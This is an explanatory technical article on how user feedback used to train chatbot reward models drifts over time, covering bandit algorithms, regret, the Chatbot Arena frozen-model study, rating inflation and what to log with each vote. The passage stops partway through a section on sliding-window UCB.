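# Detecting Drift in User Feedback with Non-Stationary Bandits, and What Stale Reward Models Get Wrong

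## User feedback as a training signal, and the bandit view of it

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly on people's judgements of their answers. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a sample of answers, and the developer fits a second model to predict such judgements, then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Some of the judges are paid annotators, and others are ordinary users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, leave an emoji, or pick the better of two answers.

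User feedback accumulates over months and years, while the users, their questions and their standards all change. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement about a faulty ChatGPT update, lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks among the signals used to train the company's models, and concedes that the company had paid too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard training methods assume fixed preferences, so an old vote counts as much as a new one and a real change of taste looks like random error in the labels. Statisticians call a process non-stationary if its probabilities change over time. They have long studied how to choose well in such a process, known as the non-stationary bandit problem, and their work supplies many of the tools for detecting drift in feedback and forgetting votes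 that no longer apply.

### From a vote to a trained model

A reward model takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a score, r(x, y), for how good the answer is. Engineers usually build one by adding a small output layer to an existing language model to produce the score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, lists demonstrations, ratings, critiques and comparisons as feedback that could train a reward model. It says the standard pipeline typically uses comparisons, in which someone sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one.

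To turn picks into scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that answer A beats answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of 0 gives each answer a 50% chance of being picked, a gap of 1 gives the better one 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) derives the training rule from this formula. Each recorded choice adds a penalty of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), and training adjusts the reward model to reduce the total penalty. If the model scores answer A 1 point above answer B, the penalty is 0.31 when the user picks A and 1.31 when the user picks B.

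Thumbs-up data need a different rule, because each vote concerns one answer and there is no rival to subtract. Here the reward model is a classifier. It outputs a probability p that the answer earns a thumbs-up, and the penalty is the binary cross-entropy

$$-\big[\,\ell \log p + (1-\ell)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

where ℓ is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. A confident p of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the thumb goes up and 2.30 if it goes down. Someone also has to decide what silence means. A developer can drop the answers that drew no click, or can count them as zeros, as Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did with heart-emoji reactions at Meta. The second choice makes p the chance of a click, which is a different thing from the chance that the user was pleased.

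The reward model then trains the policy, which is the chatbot itself seen as a rule π(y | x) that gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability. In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) the company describes the loop in plain terms: the model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated ones more likely. Left alone, this process would chase any quirk of the reward model, so developers add a charge for moving away from the policy they started with. The full objective is to maximise

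$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where π_ref is the starting policy, the KL divergence D_KL measures how far the new policy has moved from it, and β sets the price of moving. Lambert works out the exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the total is 1.

That solution makes old data a greater concern because the policy can give the majority's preferred answer more often than users prefer it. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and 73% of users prefer the first. The reward gap is then 1. With β = 0.5, the policy is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to give the first answer as the second, so it gives the first 88% of the time. If tastes later reverse and nobody refits the reward model, the policy will still give the first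 answer 88% of the time, although 73% of users now prefer the second.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting policy. DPO has the same objective as above and makes the same Bradley–Terry assumption, so the policy implicitly defines a reward model.

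### Absolute labels and comparison labels

An absolute label, such as thumbs-up, thumbs-down or "both are bad", records a user's judgment of one answer, or of whether any answer is acceptable. A comparison label records which of two answers seen together the user thinks is better. When users become harder to please, the effect on the two kinds of label is different.

As a rough illustration, suppose users give an answer of quality q a thumbs-up with probability σ(q − b), where b is their bar for a good answer. With the bar at 0, two answers of qualities 2 and 1 get thumbs-ups 88% and 73% of the time. If the bar rises to 1, those rates drop to 73% and 50%, though the answers haven't changed. A user who sees them side by side picks the better one with probability σ(2 − 1), or 73%, in both cases, because the bar cancels in the subtraction. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber,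 We're Getting Pickier*, found a similar pattern in public votes on unchanged models, where "both are bad" verdicts rose while the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024.

Despite this stability, comparison labels can't show whether answers are good enough, because under Bradley–Terry, adding the same number to every reward leaves every probability unchanged. Lambert makes the related point that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative. Two excellent answers and two useless ones can therefore produce identical records. A developer who wants to know whether users are satisfied needs absolute labels, even though these shift with users' moods. Absolute labels are also easier to collect in a chat product, since nobody has to read a second answer.

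Comparisons can drift too. If users start caring about brevity instead of warmth, the gap between two answers' ratings changes along with users' overall standard. Subtracting one rating from the other removes only changes that affect both answers equally.

### Three answer styles and a slot machine

The bandit problem is named after slot machines, which are nicknamed "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces a row of machines, or arms, each of which pays out at its own unknown rate. The gambler pulls one arm at a time and wants the largest total. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (Burtini, Loeppky and Lawrence, 2015) explains that this is hard because the gambler sees only the payoff of the arm just pulled.

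A chatbot that collects thumbs-up clicks is in the same position. The user votes on the answer shown, and nobody finds out how that user would have voted on a different one. RLHF also has a one-step structure, in which each episode consists of one prompt and one answer. Lambert notes that researchers sometimes call this a bandit problem.

Suppose the chatbot can answer in a chatty, detailed or brief style. In each round, a user asks a question, an algorithm picks the style, and the user clicks thumbs-up (reward 1) or thumbs-down (reward 0). Users approve of chatty answers 70% of the time, detailed ones 50% and brief ones 40%, but the algorithm doesn't know these rates.

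Always picking the style with the best average so far is risky, because a few unlucky early clicks can bury a good style for ever. The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule guards against this by adding a bonus to the average of any style with few tries. In the version that Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, set out, the algorithm tries each style once and from then on picks the style i with the highest value of

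$$\bar X_t(i) + B\sqrt{\frac{\xi \log t}{N_t(i)}}$$

The first term is the share of thumbs-ups among the rounds in which style i has appeared. N_t(i) is the number of those rounds, t is the number of rounds so far, B is the largest possible reward (here 1), and ξ is a constant that sets the size of the bonus (also 1 here). The average plus the bonus is the upper end of a confidence interval for the style's true approval rate, hence the name.

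If votes arrive at exactly their average rates, the rule has settled into this split after 10,000 rounds:

| Style | Average approval | Times chosen | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatty | 0.70 | 9,743 | 0.031 | 0.731 |
| Detailed | 0.50 | 173 | 0.231 | 0.731 |
| Brief | 0.40 | 84 | 0.331 | 0.731 |

The rule keeps the scores level. A style's bonus rises slowly while it goes unused, until the rule picks that style again, and each new try lowers the bonus. The best style gets 97% of the rounds, which is what a developer would want under stable conditions.

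Now suppose users' approval of chatty answers falls overnight from 70% to 30%. Nothing else changes, so the detailed style is now the best. But the chatty style's average includes 9,743 old rounds with about 6,820 thumbs-ups. After another 1,000 chatty answers with only 300 thumbs-ups, the average is still 66%. By then, about 1,100 rounds have passed since the change, and the chatty style has been used in 91% of them. The average reaches 50% only after 9,743 new chatty answers, the same number as before the change, because 50% is midway between 70% and 30%.

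The bonus helps a little, because the detailed style is tried more often as the chatty style's score falls. Even so, about 8,500 rounds pass before the detailed style gets as many new rounds as the chatty one. The delay grows with the number of rounds before the change. If the same change came after 100,000 rounds, the delay would be roughly ten times as long.

The algorithm can also miss an improvement in an unpopular style because it rarely tries that style. If nothing had changed, the rule would have picked the brief style only about eleven times in the second 10,000 rounds. If users started to like brief answers, hundreds of rounds could pass before the algorithm tried one and had any chance of detecting the change.

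### Regret and dynamic regret

Regret puts a number on these losses. Write μ(i) for the true approval rate of style i, μ* for the highest of those rates, and a_t for the style chosen in round t. In a stable world the regret after T rounds is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\mu^* - \mu(a_t)\big)$$

Over the first 10,000 rounds of the example it comes to 173 × 0.2 + 84 × 0.3, or about 60 thumbs-ups.

When the rates move, the natural yardstick moves with them. Dynamic regret compares each round with the style that is best in that round:

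$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\mu_t^* - \mu_t(a_t)\big), \qquad \mu_t^* = \max_i \mu_t(i)$$

By this measure, the algorithm lost about 1,290 thumbs-ups in the 8,500 rounds after the change, bringing the running total to 1,350. A developer who compared it only with the best single style over both periods would miss this loss. That style is still the chatty one, which would have earned about 9,560 thumbs-ups. The algorithm earned about 9,920, so its regret in this comparison is negative.

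The same problem arises with other numbers. Garivier and Moulines prove that any algorithm whose regret grows only like log T in a stable world, as UCB's does, cannot keep its dynamic regret below order T/log T once the rates can jump. Such an algorithm keeps its regret low in a stable world by rarely trying options that look bad, so it can miss their improvement. Garivier and Moulines also show that no algorithm can guarantee dynamic regret below order √T when there are jumps. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, the two bounds are about 72,000 and 1,000, so an algorithm designed for change could do much better.

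Computing either kind of regret requires the true approval rate of every style, including the ones users did not see. Burtini and colleagues note that researchers can therefore generally compute it only in simulation. A company that has only live votes has to look for indirect signs.

Choosing among three fixed styles is a great simplification. A real policy chooses among countless possible answers, the best choice depends on the prompt, and developers retrain in batches instead of after every click. Still, a reward model that gives equal weight to every vote in a long archive has the same weakness as the lifetime average. It will mostly reflect the old votes, because there are more of them.

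### The chain from user to vote

The example also assumed that all users are alike and that every one of them votes. In practice a vote is the last link in a chain: who uses the system, what they ask, what the model answers, who bothers to vote, and how they vote. Write u for the user, v = 1 if the user votes, and ℓ for the vote. The chance that a particular vote enters the data at time t is then

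$$P_t(u)\; P_t(x \mid u)\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\; P_t(v{=}1 \mid u,x,y)\; P_t(\ell \mid u,x,y,v{=}1)$$

Every factor carries a t because every factor can change.

| Link | Example of a change | Kind of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the system | Professionals join a user base of hobbyists | User-mix drift (covariate shift) |
| What they ask | More requests for personal advice | Prompt drift (covariate shift) |
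| What the model answers | An update makes answers longer | Answer drift (covariate shift) |
| Who bothers to vote | The thumbs-down button becomes easier to find | Participation drift (covariate shift, or a false appearance of concept drift) |
| How they vote | Users grow tired of flattery | Concept drift |

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of prompts, answers or users while each user's verdict on a given answer stays the same. Old votes remain accurate, though they may concern questions that few people now ask. Concept drift is a change in how likely the same answer to the same prompt is to win approval, so some old votes no longer match how users would vote today.

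Some of these changes are easy to document. OpenAI reported in May 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier, and that it had released five major updates to GPT‑4o in roughly the same period. Both the prompts and the answers were therefore changing, whether or not users' standards were.

Participation is the link product teams can most easily overlook. In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) put the share of users willing to give explicit feedback at 1 to 3%, and add that those who do often hold extreme opinions. On Meta's chatbot, Han and colleagues counted a heart reaction on about one message in a thousand. With so few voters, a small change in who votes can outweigh everything else that affects the recorded approval rate. Suppose an answer pleases 80% of users, and 2% of the pleased and 2% of the displeased vote. The recorded approval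 rate is 80%. If a redesign then makes displeased users three times as likely to vote, the recorded rate falls to 57%, even though no one's opinion has changed. In the formula, this fall appears in the last factor, the verdict among those who vote, so it is easy to mistake for concept drift.

Users seem to complain more readily than they praise. Wang and colleagues describe WildFeedback, a set of 88,920 real conversations with ChatGPT. About 12% of them contain signs of dissatisfaction and 5% contain signs of satisfaction. GPT‑4 assigned those labels from the text of the conversations, so they are better evidence of how people complain in a chat than of who presses a feedback button.

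A change in the mix of users causes a similar confusion whenever the developer does not record who voted. Suppose hobbyists approve of a particular answer to a prompt 80% of the time and professionals 40%. In the first year hobbyists cast three quarters of the votes, so the answer's approval rate is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4, or 70%. In the second year the proportions reverse and the rate falls to 50%, although neither group has changed how it votes. Because a reward model's only inputs are the prompt and the answer, this twenty-point drop looks like concept drift.

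If each vote records the user's group, the developer can check whether the rates within each group have stayed the same and, if so, reweight the old data. Counting each first-year vote from a professional three times and each one from a hobbyist one third of a time gives 50%, the correct figure for the second year, without new labels. This reweighting would not work if the hobbyists themselves had come to like the answer less. If the votes are anonymous, the developer sees 70% fall to 50% in both cases and cannot tell from those two numbers whether to reweight the old votes or replace them.

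## Finding out whether the judges have changed or something else has

Approval can fall because of a change at any step between the user and the vote. To find out whether a change in people's standards caused the fall, a team has to compare votes over time while holding the other steps fixed, or at least measure how much those steps have changed.

### How fast users and their questions change

ChatGPT gives an idea of how fast the other links can move. OpenAI publishes monthly statistics on a sample of a million consumer messages, which a language model sorts by topic. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through the files and found large shifts in little more than two years:

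| Share of requests | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| From users aged 18 to 24 | 39.3% | 30.6% |
| From users aged 65 and over | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| From users with typically feminine names | 42.2% | 51.8% |

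The fall in programming requests doesn't prove that people write less code with AI. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only accounts that individuals manage and leaves out Codex, the company's coding agent, so some programmers may have moved there. Whether they moved or stopped makes little difference to a reward model fitted to chat feedback, because a smaller share of the new votes will concern code.

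The user base had already changed considerably before July 2024. Axios' *The ChatGPT gender gap is closing* (2025) cites OpenAI's estimate that as many as 80% of users were male in the first weeks after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that, among users whose first names suggest a gender, 37% had typically feminine names in January 2024 and 52% in July 2025. These figures are rough because OpenAI guesses gender from names. The study behind them, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), also found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of all messages. By June 2026, more than half of active users wrote mainly in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

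Shifts of this size can still explain only a small part of a change in approval. Work requests fell by 19.4 percentage points as a share of the total. Suppose users approve of answers to work requests 10 points more often than answers to personal ones. The new mix then lowers overall approval by 19.4% of 10 points, or about 1.9 points. Even a complete switch from work to personal requests would lower it by only 10 points. A team that sees approval fall by 20 points can do this calculation for each group it records, and will often find that a change in the mix of those groups cannot be the main cause.

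The same people also change what they ask over time, so a team that follows the same voters does not hold their prompts fixed. OpenAI found that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task, though the second figure is a cumulative count and can only rise. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) studied the complete chat histories donated by 300 fairly heavy users, about 138,000 conversations between December 2022 and January 2026. Over time these users raised a wider range of topics, including more questions about health and mental health. The share of conversations in which they took up at least one of the model's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%.

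### Judging models that never change

Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, comes much closer to a controlled experiment. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes that one is better, that they tie, or that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a model's reputation can't sway it. Many of the models were fixed versions that the public judged for months.

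Chen and colleagues kept only these frozen models from the site's public log. They accepted 33 dated versions, such as gpt-4-0314, that vendors publish as unchanging, and 73 models whose weights anyone can download as a single fixed file. They excluded 23 names that could point to a changing model, such as "gemini-pro" without a date. That left 2,231 pairs of models and 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024.

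Their reasoning starts from a simple model of a verdict. A voter sees answers of quality q_A and q_B and has a threshold r that an answer must reach to be acceptable. The voter presses "both are bad" when

$$\max(q_A, q_B) < r$$

With the models frozen, these rejections can become more common if voters raise their threshold, or if they read more closely and notice more flaws. Both are changes in the judges. The only other possibility is that the answers got worse for an outside reason, such as harder prompts or a new server setting. Most of the study's tests are meant to rule that out.

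The site-wide average is no use for telling whether voters have changed, because the mix of models changes too. Suppose voters reject both answers from a weak pair of models 30% of the time and from a strong pair 10% of the time, and the weak pair gets three quarters of the votes. The overall rejection rate is 25%. A year later, voters are harsher and reject both answers from the weak pair 40% of the time and from the strong pair 20% of the time, but the strong pair now gets three quarters of the votes. The overall rate is still 25%, even though the rate for each pair rose by 10 points.

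Chen and colleagues avoid this by comparing each pair only with itself:

$$\text{BothBad}_{ipt} = \alpha_p + \beta\,\text{Months}_t + x_i'\gamma + \varepsilon_{ipt}$$

The left side is 1 if the voter casting vote i, on pair p at time t, marks both answers as bad, and 0 otherwise. The term α_p is a pair fixed effect, a separate base rate for each pair that accounts for how good its two models are. Months is the number of months since 1 May 2023, x_i holds any recorded features of the prompt, and ε is the residual. The coefficient of interest is β, the monthly change in the rate at which voters reject both answers from the same two models.

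It came to 1.71 percentage points a month, on an average rejection rate of 17.1%. In 2024 alone it was 1.91. The site behaved like the example above. Its overall rejection rate was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, although a typical model from the end of the period should score about 78% against one from the start. For the same pairs, the rate rose 17.8 percentage points between those months.

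A rise of 17.8 points in fifteen months is about 1.2 points a month. The 1.71 figure is higher because it gives more weight to pairs with many votes, and 92% of the votes came in 2024. Most pairs were also on the site only briefly. The typical vote was on a pair that the public judged over about two months, so the long trend combines many short, overlapping ones. Among the few pairs with at least six months of votes, rejections rose by 1.10 points a month. The direction of the trend is clearer than its speed. Fourteen pairs had at least fifty votes in each of two periods, May–October 2023 and February–August 2024, and rejections rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average.

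Votes from the same week are not independent, because a news story or a fault on the site can affect all of them. If Chen and colleagues had allowed only for correlation between votes on the same pair, the standard error of their 1.71 estimate would have been 0.07 points. Allowing for weekly shocks as well raised it to 0.18 points. A million votes over 68 weeks therefore give a much less precise estimate of a trend than a million independent votes would.

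### What happened to the comparison labels

The extra rejections replaced decisive votes (those that pick a winner), which fell by 1.62 points a month, while ties hardly changed. To see whether voters also changed their minds about which model was better, Chen and colleagues used a Bradley–Terry model to rate every model from its wins and losses over the whole period. They then tracked how often the higher-rated model won the decisive votes. In 2024 the trend was 0.00 points a month. The 95% confidence interval allows a total change of up to 1.9 points in either direction over the 7.4 months, compared with a rise of about 14 points in rejections.

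The comparisons were less steady in 2023. The stronger model's share of decisive votes fell to 9.4 points below its May 2023 level, then settled at 4 to 6 points below it from December. A straight line fitted to the whole period has a slope of +0.13 and doesn't show this fall. The fall may mean little, because the early votes were few and covered a small set of models, but the evidence that comparison labels are stable comes from 2024.

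Even then, the flat line is an average, so an upward drift in one pair's result could cancel a downward drift in another's. A higher threshold also changes which contests end in a decisive vote, since a voter who rejects both answers doesn't pick a winner. The stronger model's share stays flat only if the contests that drop out would have gone much like the ones that remain.

### Prompts, servers and buttons

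Chen and colleagues repeated the estimate many times, each time holding something else fixed or keeping only some of the votes. These are the main results:

| Comparison, always within the same pair of models | Rise per month (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| No further controls | 1.71 | 0.18 |
| Same prompt language, content and difficulty | 1.63 | 0.15 |
| Also same prompt length, and single or multiple turns | 1.57 | 0.15 |
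| Only easy English prompts with a single turn | 1.30 | 0.17 |
| Only dated OpenAI and Anthropic models | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Only models with stable answer length | 1.16 | 0.16 |
| Within periods between major interface changes | 2.61 | 0.48 |
| Within periods between any interface changes | 1.03 | 0.31 |
| Same voter | 1.90 | 0.13 |
| Same voter judging the same pair again | 2.30 | 0.68 |
| Newcomers' first votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 | 0.13 |

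The prompt controls depend on consistent labels. After the prompts were collected, LMSYS, the research organisation that ran the site, had one language model tag them all against the same seven criteria, such as whether a prompt needs domain knowledge or problem-solving. "Complex" therefore means the same thing for a prompt from 2023 as for one from 2024. If different annotators had tagged the prompts as they came in, the tags could have drifted.

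The log doesn't contain the prompts, and tags are still a poor substitute for them. The closest thing to a test on identical prompts uses only those the log flags as recurring often. For these prompts, the rise was 1.61 points a month with a standard error of 0.96, so the result is also compatible with no rise.

Chen and colleagues also calculated how strong the effect of unrecorded prompt features would have to be to cancel the whole trend. Under the usual assumption, which here means that a complete description of the prompts could explain 2.6% of the variation in votes, the effect would have to be 36 times as strong as that of the recorded features. If a complete description could explain 10%, it would have to be 2.7 times as strong, which is still a demanding requirement.

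A frozen model can also give different answers if the company running it changes the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before the user's message) or the length limit. Chen and colleagues used the answer lengths in the log to look for signs of such changes. Only eight of the 40 models they checked had stable lengths. The answers of gpt-4-0314 shrank by 0.1% a month over thirteen months, while those of llama-3-70b-instruct grew by 5.9% a month even though its weights never changed. Among pairs of length-stable models, the rise in rejections was 1.16 points a month, about a third below the main estimate. Those pairs differ from the rest in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure how much the companies' changes contributed. The check would also miss a change that made answers worse without affecting their length.

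To check the interface, the team searched the public code of the voting page and found 56 changes, eleven of them large. Rejections jumped by an average of 1.6 points, up or down, at the large changes, and by the same amount at 36 placebo dates when nothing major had happened. The largest jump came on 7 August 2024, along with a surge in traffic, and without that final week the main estimate drops to 1.56. The code history gives the date a programmer saved each change, which may not be the day visitors first saw it.

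### The same voters, and newcomers

If sceptics had gradually replaced enthusiasts on Arena, verdicts would have become harsher without any individual changing. Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing voters with themselves. Among 24,508 voters who took part over at least a month, rejections of the same pairs rose by 1.90 points a month. In 3,437 cases where the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30, with a wider margin of error.

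However, regular voters might be growing tired of the site or getting better at spotting flaws with practice. Holding the number of earlier votes constant reduces the rise to 1.50. Newcomers provide a separate check because they have no earlier votes. For each month later that a newcomer arrived, the chance of a "both are bad" vote on a given pair was 1.25 points higher. First-time voters in August 2024 were 11.6 points more likely to reject the same pair than those in May 2023.

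A general rise in standards would explain why both the regulars and the newcomers became harsher. The change among newcomers alone would prove little, since the people who arrived in 2024 may have differed from those who arrived in 2023, but that difference cannot explain why the regulars also became harsher. Nor can weariness with the site explain both changes, because the newcomers had only just arrived.

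This argument depends on recognising returning voters, and Arena identified voters only by network address. An office or a household can share one address, so some "regulars" may be several people, and a change in who votes from that address would look like a change in one voter's preferences. A returning voter on a new network, meanwhile, counts as a newcomer. Both mistakes make the two tests harder to separate. A company whose chatbot has user accounts can identify returning users more reliably.

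It's also unclear why standards rose. The most obvious explanation is that people got used to better AI, but the data can't separate that effect from the effect of anything else that grew over the same months, because the average rating of the models on the site rose almost in a straight line over time (a correlation of 0.99). Seeing a strong model in one round did not make voters harsher in the next, so if people adapt to better AI, they seem to do it slowly. The votes also can't distinguish a higher threshold from closer scrutiny, because both produce the same click. Chen and colleagues suggest an experiment that shows people stronger or weaker AI and then has them rate the same saved answers, including some with known flaws.

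How a reward model should be updated depends on why users now approve of fewer answers. If they have raised their threshold, they want better answers in general, and lowering every old approval rate would suit them. It would not suit users who have learned to spot invented citations, because what they want is fewer invented citations.

The data end in August 2024, and Arena's voters are people who enjoy comparing chatbots. A rise of 1.71 points a month is about 21 points a year, which can't continue for long because the share can't exceed 100%. Someone working with feedback from 2026 should treat the direction of the drift as a warning and measure its speed again.

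### Subtracting the drift of other models

Suppose a company tracks one fixed model and sees "both are bad" votes on pairs that include it rise from 15% in January to 24% in June. If the rate for pairs without the model rose by 8 points over the same months, that general rise accounts for all but 1 point of the increase, which on its own would look like a decline in the model.

Chen and colleagues ran this check on the eighteen frozen models that had at least 10,000 votes spread over at least four months. For each model they took these steps:

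1. Set aside every pair that includes the model.
2. Estimate, from the remaining frozen pairs, how far the rejection rate stood above or below its starting level in each calendar month.
3. Subtract that month's figure from the verdicts on the model's own pairs.
4. Measure the trend that remains, again comparing each pair only with itself.

Before the correction, rejections rose significantly for seventeen of the eighteen models, and the average rise across all eighteen was 1.40 points a month. After the correction, the average was 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant upward trend and one had a downward trend, so the correction works well on average but does not remove the trend for every model.

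This test is fair because step 2 leaves out the model's own pairs. If it included them, the model's trend would help set the correction, which would then automatically shrink that trend.

The result shows that nearly all of the drift was common to the models, but not that the judges caused it, because harder prompts or a new page layout could also have affected every model at once. The evidence about the judges comes from the tests on prompts, interface and voters. The subtraction may still be enough for a team that only wants to know whether its own model has got worse. A later section discusses whether the same idea would allow old votes to be pooled with new ones.

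### When ratings rise instead

Standards can also fall. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) studied a large online labour market in which employers rate freelancers from one to five stars. The average rating rose from 3.74 in early 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of jobs with a perfect five went from 33% to 85% in six years. Ratings also rose in the four other marketplaces for which they had data.

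Unlike a frozen model, the freelancers may have improved, so the researchers looked for a second measure of satisfaction that was less likely to drift. For some months the platform had also asked employers for a private score that neither the freelancer nor other employers would see. Private scores fell while public scores for the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28.4% had publicly given more than four stars.

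Because the private scores covered only a short period, Filippas and colleagues used written comments for the longer one. They trained a model on early reviews to predict the star rating from the text, then applied it to later reviews. If s is the rating an employer gave and ŝ(a) is the rating the early model predicts from the comment a, the estimate of inflation is the average of

$$s - \hat s(a)$$

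Suppose the later comments would have earned 4.2 stars by the early standard, but employers gave 4.8. Then 0.6 stars of the rise is inflation. By this method, lower standards account for more than half of the rise over six years. The estimate is probably too low, because if employers' comments also grew kinder, the method would count that as greater satisfaction.

The researchers attribute the inflation to employers not wanting to harm a freelancer or deal with an angry one. As high ratings became normal, a mediocre one did more harm. A later change supports this explanation. After ten months, the platform began to show averages of the private scores to other employers, and those scores immediately started to climb, while the tone of the written comments hardly changed.

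Nobody loses a job over a thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer, and Filippas and colleagues expect less inflation where ratings are less personal. That may be why the drift on Arena went in the opposite direction. Still, a team shouldn't assume a direction in advance, and a redesign that makes the chatbot seem more like a person could make users somewhat more reluctant to complain.

Newcomers can slow this kind of inflation. Garg and Johari (2018), in *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, tested new rating questions on an online labour market and found no overall inflation during the test. Clients who gave many ratings became more generous, perhaps by a full point after 100 ratings, but a steady supply of new clients kept the average down. On Arena, newcomers did not offset the change, because each month's arrivals started out harsher than the last.

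A chatbot team can use the second-measure method by training a classifier on early conversations to predict from a user's next message whether they gave a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. If thumbs-downs become more common while users sound as content in their messages as before, either people have changed how they use the button or different people are pressing it. The method is less reliable here than in the labour market because few chatbot users vote, whereas about 82% of employers left feedback. It also can't replace frozen models, because a user who has become harder to please will probably click thumbs-down and write a sharper message, just as they would if the answers had become worse.

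### What to record with every vote

The public Arena log contains the two models, the vote, a scrambled voter identifier, the time, the prompt's language and tags, the number of turns, the lengths of the prompt and answers, and flags for code, maths and refusals. That was enough for most of the tests above. The weak points of the study show what else a team should keep:

| Field | What it lets the team check |
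|---|---|
| Exact model version, system prompt, sampling settings and length limit | Whether the answers changed under the same product name |
| Full prompt and answer, or a permanent identifier for each | Whether the same answer to the same prompt gets a different verdict |
| Language, topic, difficulty, number of turns, length and refusals | Whether the questions or answers changed |
| Time of the answer and time of the vote | Monthly trends and weekly shocks |
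| Scrambled account identifier, sign-up date and number of earlier votes | Whether the same voters changed, and whether newcomers differ |
| Country, subscription plan and any other group the user has agreed to share | Whether the mix of users changed |
| Version of the interface, with the wording and position of the buttons | Whether votes jumped after a redesign |
| Every answer shown, including those that drew no vote | Whether different people started voting |
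| The probability with which the system chose each model or answer | Whether users saw a different selection |
| Choice between answers and verdict on acceptability, as separate votes | Whether the ranking moved or only the bar |
| The user's next message | Whether a second measure of satisfaction agrees |

The log is only useful if some of the models or answers in it stay the same. Arena had frozen models only because nobody had removed them. A company that replaces its model every few months has to keep an old version running and send it a small share of traffic, or show raters a fixed set of saved answers. Saved answers are the stricter test, since a frozen model still receives new prompts.

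Collecting separate votes requires a small change to the interface. Arena's visitors could either pick a winner or reject both answers, so when they rejected both, the log didn't record which was better. Chen and colleagues recommend asking each time which answer is better and whether it is good enough.

Some of these fields can be filled in later. A team that keeps its prompts can tag years of them at once, as LMSYS did, which also makes the tags more consistent. The state of the system at the time of a vote is much harder to recover. Chen and colleagues had to infer the state of the interface from the dates of code changes, and their only evidence about the servers was the length of the answers.

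## Forgetting old feedback: discounting and sliding windows

In the earlier example with three answer styles, the lifetime average hid a fall in approval for thousands of rounds because every old vote still counted in full. An algorithm can avoid this by gradually reducing the weight of old votes or by dropping them. Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed a version of the UCB rule that takes the first approach in 2006. Garivier and Moulines analysed it and added a version that uses only the latest rounds.

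### Fading weights and fixed windows

Discounted UCB has a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1. After each round the algorithm multiplies the weight of every past vote by γ, so a vote that is k rounds old has weight γ^k. Write a_s for the style shown in round s and X_s for the vote on it, 1 or 0. Each style i has an effective count and a weighted average:

$$W_i=\sum_{s\,:\,a_s=i}\gamma^{\,t-s},\qquad \hat\mu_i=\frac{\sum_{s\,:\,a_s=i}\gamma^{\,t-s}X_s}{W_i}$$

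The sums cover the rounds up to the present one, t, in which style i appeared. Ten votes that have each lost half their weight add 5 to the effective count. After trying each style once, the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Give each style i the score

$$\hat\mu_i+2B\sqrt{\frac{\xi\log W}{W_i}},\qquad W=\sum_j W_j$$

2. Show the style with the highest score and collect the vote.
3. Multiply every style's effective count, and its weighted total of thumbs-ups, by γ.
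4. Add 1 to the count of the style just shown, and add the vote to its total.

As before, B is the largest possible reward and ξ sets the size of the bonus. The effective counts add up to W, which is at most 1/(1 − γ), and this bound is a measure of the algorithm's memory.

Step 3 applies to every style, including those nobody saw. An unused style keeps its average, but its effective count shrinks and its bonus grows until the algorithm tries it again. This is a form of forced exploration, which means deliberately showing options that look inferior to detect changes in them. Ordinary UCB also raises the bonus of an unused style, but only as fast as √log t.

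Sliding-Window UCB gives equal weight to the last τ rounds and none to earlier ones. Its score is

$$\hat\mu_i+B\sqrt{\frac{\xi\log\min(t,\tau)}{N_i}}$$

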